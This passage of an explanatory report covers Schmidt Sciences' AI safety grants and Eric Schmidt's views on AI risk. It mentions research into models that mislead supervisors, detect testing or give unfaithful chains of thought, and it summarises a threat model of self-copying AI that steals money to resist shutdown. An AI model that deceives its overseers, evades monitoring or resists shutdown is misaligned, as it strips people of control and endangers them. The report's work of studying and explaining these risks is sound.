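Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon are trying to make models' explanations of their own reasoning more trustworthy. Many models write out their steps, known as a "chain of thought", before answering. But these steps don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, according to Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. Supervisors could read the chain of thought to catch a model planning something harmful, but only if it reflects the model's real reasoning. At least five of the 20 inference-time projects are about whether people can read, trust or monitor a model's chain of thought.

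Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study motivated reasoning, in which people start from the conclusion they want and then find arguments for it. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) describes the aim as finding out when, why and how LLMs do something similar. A model might, for example, judge the same evidence differently depending on what the user seems to believe. Each explanation could look careful, so a reader who saw only one would have little reason to be suspicious.

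The program page lists no results for any of the projects. Under the terms of the inference-time call, those projects should finish between the second half of 2026 and early 2027.

Some grantees also have support from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), another large funder of AI safety research. Thilo Hagendorff has funding from both organizations to study deceptive agents and models that detect when they are being tested, according to the University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026). George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports that Shi Feng, who studies how models learn to mislead their supervisors, received $820,000 from Coefficient Giving as well as money from Schmidt Sciences. In cases like these, Schmidt Sciences is adding to research that might have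 gone ahead on a smaller scale without it.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI. The partners planned to provide up to $20 million, with grants of up to $1.3 million per project plus computing resources, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). They also hoped to attract venture capital for companies that make AI safety tools.

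In February 2026 UK AISI announced the first 60 grants and £12 million in new money, which brought the fund's total to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, which it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

Schmidt Sciences has not said how much it contributed. The July 2025 announcement named it as one of nine backers, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several public bodies.

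### Ties to AI companies

Some of the companies whose products the grantees study help pay for the research or supply models for it. OpenAI has provided access to its models since the program began, and Google DeepMind co-funds the multi-agent call. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, one of the grantees, was on OpenAI's board when Schmidt Sciences announced the first grants. Kolter and Bengio are also on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

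Schmidt Sciences has also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, together with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The nonprofit that first managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by the same four companies, then took over managing the fund, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum therefore now controls any Schmidt Sciences money that remained in the fund.

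Researchers may avoid embarrassing a company that they depend on for money or access. Companies could also influence which questions researchers study. The multi-agent call excludes work on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, a subject that could be awkward for a large AI company. There is no need to suspect Google's influence, even though one of the three papers that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind. The call describes the subject as a separate research agenda, and Schmidt Sciences was already avoiding non-technical topics in 2024.

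There is also a good case for such ties. Without access to the newest models, academics would have to study older or smaller ones, and their findings might not apply to the systems that most people use. AI companies would have to put many of the findings into practice, and the program's annual meeting introduces grantees to their safety researchers. Google DeepMind argues more broadly that no single lab can solve multi-agent safety and that a diverse group of independent researchers will make safety standards more transparent. The choice of grantees is also somewhat reassuring, since the first group included Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, known for *AI Snake Oil*, a critique of exaggerated claims about AI.

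OpenAI's credits are probably a minor problem. Anyone can buy access to its public models, so a researcher who lost the credits could pay out of the grant. Interpretability researchers depend on the company even less, because they need access to a model's internal workings, which OpenAI's credits don't provide.

The joint call gives companies a more direct role. Schmidt Sciences manages its operations, but all the parties supporting the call consider the applications, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Google DeepMind can therefore have a say in who studies the safety of agents like its own. A project's funder may also add "limitations or guidance" to the award if the recipient agrees. Schmidt Sciences could address much of the concern about company influence by publishing each project's funder and conditions when the first awards come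 out.

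## What Eric Schmidt says about AI risk

Eric Schmidt thinks advanced AI could escape human control or help terrorists kill huge numbers of people, but he also thinks the United States should keep building it. Since 2023 he has opposed a pause, and he has gone from wanting industry to write the rules to supporting some legislation. In the second half of 2026 he spoke more about jobs, China and the public's dislike of AI.

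### Dangerous and "underhyped"

When Schmidt Sciences launched its safety program in February 2025, Schmidt warned that AI systems might act against human values and interests, but added that "this risk is not inevitable". According to the launch announcement, he had also just written an op-ed for *The Wall Street Journal* on the need for safety protocols when companies develop and release AI.

Nine months later, he seemed to make the opposite point in the announcement of the 2025 AI2050 fellows: "AI is underhyped, especially when it comes to its potential to benefit humanity" (quoted in the Simons Foundation's *CCA Senior Research Scientist Shirley Ho Named an AI2050 Senior Fellow*).

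The two statements are broadly consistent. "Underhyped" is a claim about how much AI will change, and someone who expects enormous changes has more reason to worry about losing control of them. Schmidt had combined the two ideas in December 2024, when he told Schmidt Sciences that the benefits "can far outweigh the challenges" but that this would take "thoughtful action today". The tone probably differs mainly because one announcement was for safety grants and the other was for a program about AI's benefits.

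### The dangers he names

Schmidt's best-known warning is about AI that improves itself. In December 2024 he told ABC News that once a system can do this, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". The interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, asked whether such a system could prevent that. Schmidt replied that "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", according to Futurism's *The technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions*.

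Schmidt's later work suggests that unplugging an AI might fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI that copies itself into scattered data centers and steals money to expand, so shutting down any one data center wouldn't stop it. It also describes a slower loss of control, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another to AI because competitors who do so move faster, until nobody can switch the AI off without wrecking the economy.

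The same paper covers deliberate misuse of AI. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A similar group guided by AI might make and spread an engineered virus. Schmidt and his co-authors also fear attacks on power grids and water systems. They think the attacker has the advantage in both cases, because a virus spreads faster than scientists can develop a cure and the software that runs infrastructure can go unpatched for years.

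Speaking by video to the Sydney Dialogue, a security and technology conference, Schmidt also called "targeted misinformation" the most obvious downside of AI, according to ChannelNews' *Ex-Google Boss Says We Will Need To ‘Unplug’ AI*.

### When he expects them

Schmidt usually doubles the timeline of what he calls the "San Francisco consensus", the view common among people who build AI that it will transform the world within a few years. In Paris in July 2025, he gave the consensus as about three years and his own estimate as about six, according to RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*. At Harvard that December, he said that people in San Francisco expected self-improving AI in two years and added, "I double that to four years," according to The Sociable.

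Schmidt's predicted date therefore moved from about 2031 to about 2029 in five months. The Paris estimate was for a broad transformation and the Harvard one was for self-improvement, so they may not be strictly comparable. The doubling also looks more like a rule of thumb than a separate forecast, so any error in AI researchers' date would carry over to his.

### From self-regulation to light regulation

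In spring 2023, Schmidt opposed a proposed six-month pause in AI development, saying it would benefit China (Prakash, 2023). A month later, he argued that industry should write the rules for AI because government policy could restrict the technology too soon (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*).

By the ABC interview, Schmidt had changed his mind about who should make decisions about AI. "The technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions," he said, and he called for a consensus on guardrails. He said government oversight was not happening as it should, but he was pleased that companies were reporting their safety steps to the government, according to MediaPost's *Former Google Chairman Thinks There May Be A Time To Unplug AI*.

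*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends "light-touch legislation", such as mandatory testing and clearer rules on who is liable for harm, and rejects both a hands-off approach and nationalization. Schmidt has not changed his mind about a pause. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that major powers won't stop voluntarily, because their armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause and nobody could check that the others had stopped.

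### Superintelligence Strategy

"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, is Schmidt's fullest statement on AI risk. He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They treat AI as a national security problem and draw heavily on the history of nuclear weapons.

They write about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect it to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research themselves. Suppose one system could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner ran 10,000 copies. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to ten times, a decade of progress would take one year.

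According to the paper, losing control is "highly likely and the default" if anyone runs this process at full speed. That sounds much bleaker than Schmidt's "not inevitable" a month earlier, but it depends on people choosing to go at full speed, and the paper is mostly about how to stop them.

**Deterrence.** The authors call their main idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The argument goes as follows:

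1. A country tries to build superintelligence before its rivals.
2. If it succeeds, it could dominate them. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger.
3. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, whichever outcome they expect.
4. They are able to stop it, because AI projects are easy to spy on and data centers are hard to defend.
5. Each country can foresee this, so none makes the attempt.

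Sabotage could start quietly, with spies reading a company's internal messages and hackers then introducing faults that make a new model perform worse. If that failed, a country could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Burying data centers would not solve the problem, according to the paper, because insiders and hackers could still get in. Building underground could also take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

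Schmidt and his co-authors think this standoff already exists to some extent. To keep it stable, they want countries to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a site that only runs chatbots. They also want the standoff to end eventually. Once countries trust one another more, they could develop superintelligence slowly under international supervision and share the benefits.

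**Nonproliferation.** Threats work less well on terrorists, so the second part of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track each chip. Chips could also check their own location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut down if smuggled abroad. AI companies would protect their models from theft, block requests for help with weapons, and verify the identity of customers who need access to risky biological knowledge. The strategy describes publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any AI capable of creating weapons of mass destruction as irresponsible, because nobody could take them back.

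The third part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is about national competitiveness. It recommends that Western countries make more of their own AI chips, because most advanced ones come from Taiwan, which China might invade. It also recommends more drone manufacturing and easier immigration for AI scientists. AI agents would be legally required to take reasonable care, not to lie, and to be loyal to the people they work for. To spread the gains from automation, governments could tax AI services or give each citizen control over a share of computing power.

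### Objections to the strategy

The most obvious objection is that the paper encourages countries to attack one another's data centers. The authors deny this, saying they are describing a situation that may soon exist, much as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. Their denial is only partly convincing, because they also suggest that governments expand their "arsenal of cyberattacks" against AI projects. Their reason is that a country with good cyberweapons is less likely to resort to missiles.

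Soon after publication, analysts at the research organization RAND raised a more serious objection, that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear deterrence stops countries from using weapons they already have, while MAIM has to stop them from developing dangerous AI in the first place. A nuclear attack is also unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual and much of it is secret, so a rival might strike a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one until it was too late.

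*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to address this problem with better information, from both spying and inspections. AI systems might even inspect a data center's code and report whether it was following the rules, without revealing any secrets. But the paper rejects a voluntary pause partly because nobody could verify it, and MAIM depends on verification too. Schmidt and his coauthors would reply that the threat of sabotage changes the incentives, since a country that refuses inspection risks losing its data center. That is a real difference from a voluntary pause, but MAIM still requires rivals to judge correctly, under pressure, which projects are worth a confrontation between nuclear powers.

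### China, jobs and public opinion

Schmidt later emphasized using AI widely more than reaching superintelligence first. In an August 2025 *New York Times* essay, he and Selina Xu, who works for him on China and AI policy, criticized Silicon Valley's fixation on artificial general intelligence and argued that the United States should learn from China's focus on putting existing AI to use. In February 2026, he warned that Europe would depend on foreign technology unless it invested in computing and open-source models, according to Capacity's *Ex-Google CEO warns Europe risks AI dependence on US and China* (2026).

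By mid-2026 Schmidt was saying that China was only about half a year behind the United States in AI, and that export controls had failed to stop it (ZN.ua's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»* summarizes his remarks in Ukrainian). This doesn't undermine the paper's proposals on chips, which are mainly about terrorists and rogue states, but it makes the paper's warning about racing more pressing. If the United States is only six months ahead and determined to stay there, American companies have little time for extra safety work.

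Schmidt has also put more emphasis on jobs. In July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists and technology leaders in signing an open letter on the economic effects of AI. *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the signatories warned of large-scale job losses and wrote that leaders "must act now" to build guardrails and institutions.

In October Schmidt gave a blunter version to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He guessed that a company with 10,000 employees has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", mostly because AI can do the work of coordinating everyone else. He said employers should find a legal and humane way to let them go (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*). He expects the job losses that the letter warned about, and he seems to regard them as a normal gain in efficiency.

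A Ukrainian summary of the same interview, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), adds that Schmidt was worried about people trusting online "friends" who are really AI bots. It also gives a forecast of five to ten years for artificial general intelligence, but attributes it to unnamed experts, so it is not good evidence that Schmidt has pushed back his own dates.

Schmidt's most recent remarks came in November 2026, after US elections that showed growing hostility to AI and data centers. He told Axios, "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits," and complained that it talks about the negatives without the positives. Eric Hal Schwartz disagreed in TechRadar, arguing that millions of people have used AI and can appreciate it while disliking its effects.

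This complaint is harder to reconcile with Schmidt's warnings than his claim that AI is "underhyped", because he has often spoken negatively about AI himself. Public worry is also one of the main reasons politicians would adopt the guardrails he has called for, so better marketing could make those guardrails less likely.

### His investments in AI and defense

Schmidt owns about 1% of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, according to unnamed sources in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. He invested tens of millions of dollars in 2021, when the company was worth $461 million. *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the investment was part of a $124 million funding round. Schmidt declined to comment, and it is unclear whether he has sold any shares.

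Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. If Schmidt still held his 1% stake, it was worth about $17 billion, more than 50 times what the Schmidts' fund spent in 2024.

He has also invested in the AI companies Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. Mistral is known for publishing the weights of its models, which *Superintelligence Strategy* would forbid for the most dangerous systems. His investment is consistent with the paper as long as Mistral's models stay below the threshold for that ban, but he has a financial interest in where governments set the threshold.

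Schmidt founded White Stork, a startup that makes AI drones, according to Movieguide's *We Need to Think About ‘Unplugging’ AI Technology*. He has called the technology "the future of war" and insists that a human must stay in control of such weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* is slightly more permissive, arguing that human approval matters most for severe or escalatory attacks and may matter less for each minor one. The paper also calls for more drone manufacturing, which could benefit his company.

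Gizmodo has criticized Schmidt for warning about dangerous AI while selling an AI defense product. The product is a reason to be careful with his advice on drones, but it doesn't explain his overall views well. Mandatory testing would impose costs on Anthropic as well as its competitors. His opposition to a pause is easier to connect to his investments, since he had owned part of Anthropic for about two years when he first argued against one. He may well have believed the argument about China anyway.

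### Google and government

After stepping down as Google's chief executive in 2011, Schmidt was executive chairman of Google and then of its parent company, Alphabet, until January 2018. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 to advise the government. In its final report in 2021, the commission urged the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China, so his views on competition predate his warnings about superintelligence.

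In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. More than a dozen officials in the office, which had a staff of about 140, had ties to Schmidt, and its general counsel had raised ethical concerns. Schmidt Futures replied that the office was chronically underfunded and that other organizations also helped pay for staff. Outside funding of this kind was an established practice, but few other funders had a founder with so much money invested in the technologies the office advised on.

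### Have his interests affected the grants?

Some of Schmidt's interests overlap with the people Schmidt Sciences funds. Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, was an early AI2050 senior fellow. Hendrycks won an AI2050 fellowship in 2023, and his Center for AI Safety later provided computing for the safety program's first grantees. Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences have both funded the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund.

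None of this shows that Schmidt's investments or opinions changed a grant. Li won the fellowship before World Labs started in 2024, and Hendrycks won his more than a year before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. Both were prominent enough in AI to be plausible choices without any connection to Schmidt. The joint funds pay for outside research and do not invest in Anthropic.

Subtler influence, such as turning down research that might embarrass Anthropic, would be hard to detect from outside because Schmidt Sciences does not publish the proposals it rejects.

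According to InternetUA, Schmidt said in the October interview that his priority now is to build up capital to pay for basic science. If he uses his Anthropic shares for this, the budget for studying AI risks could depend partly on how well an AI company does.
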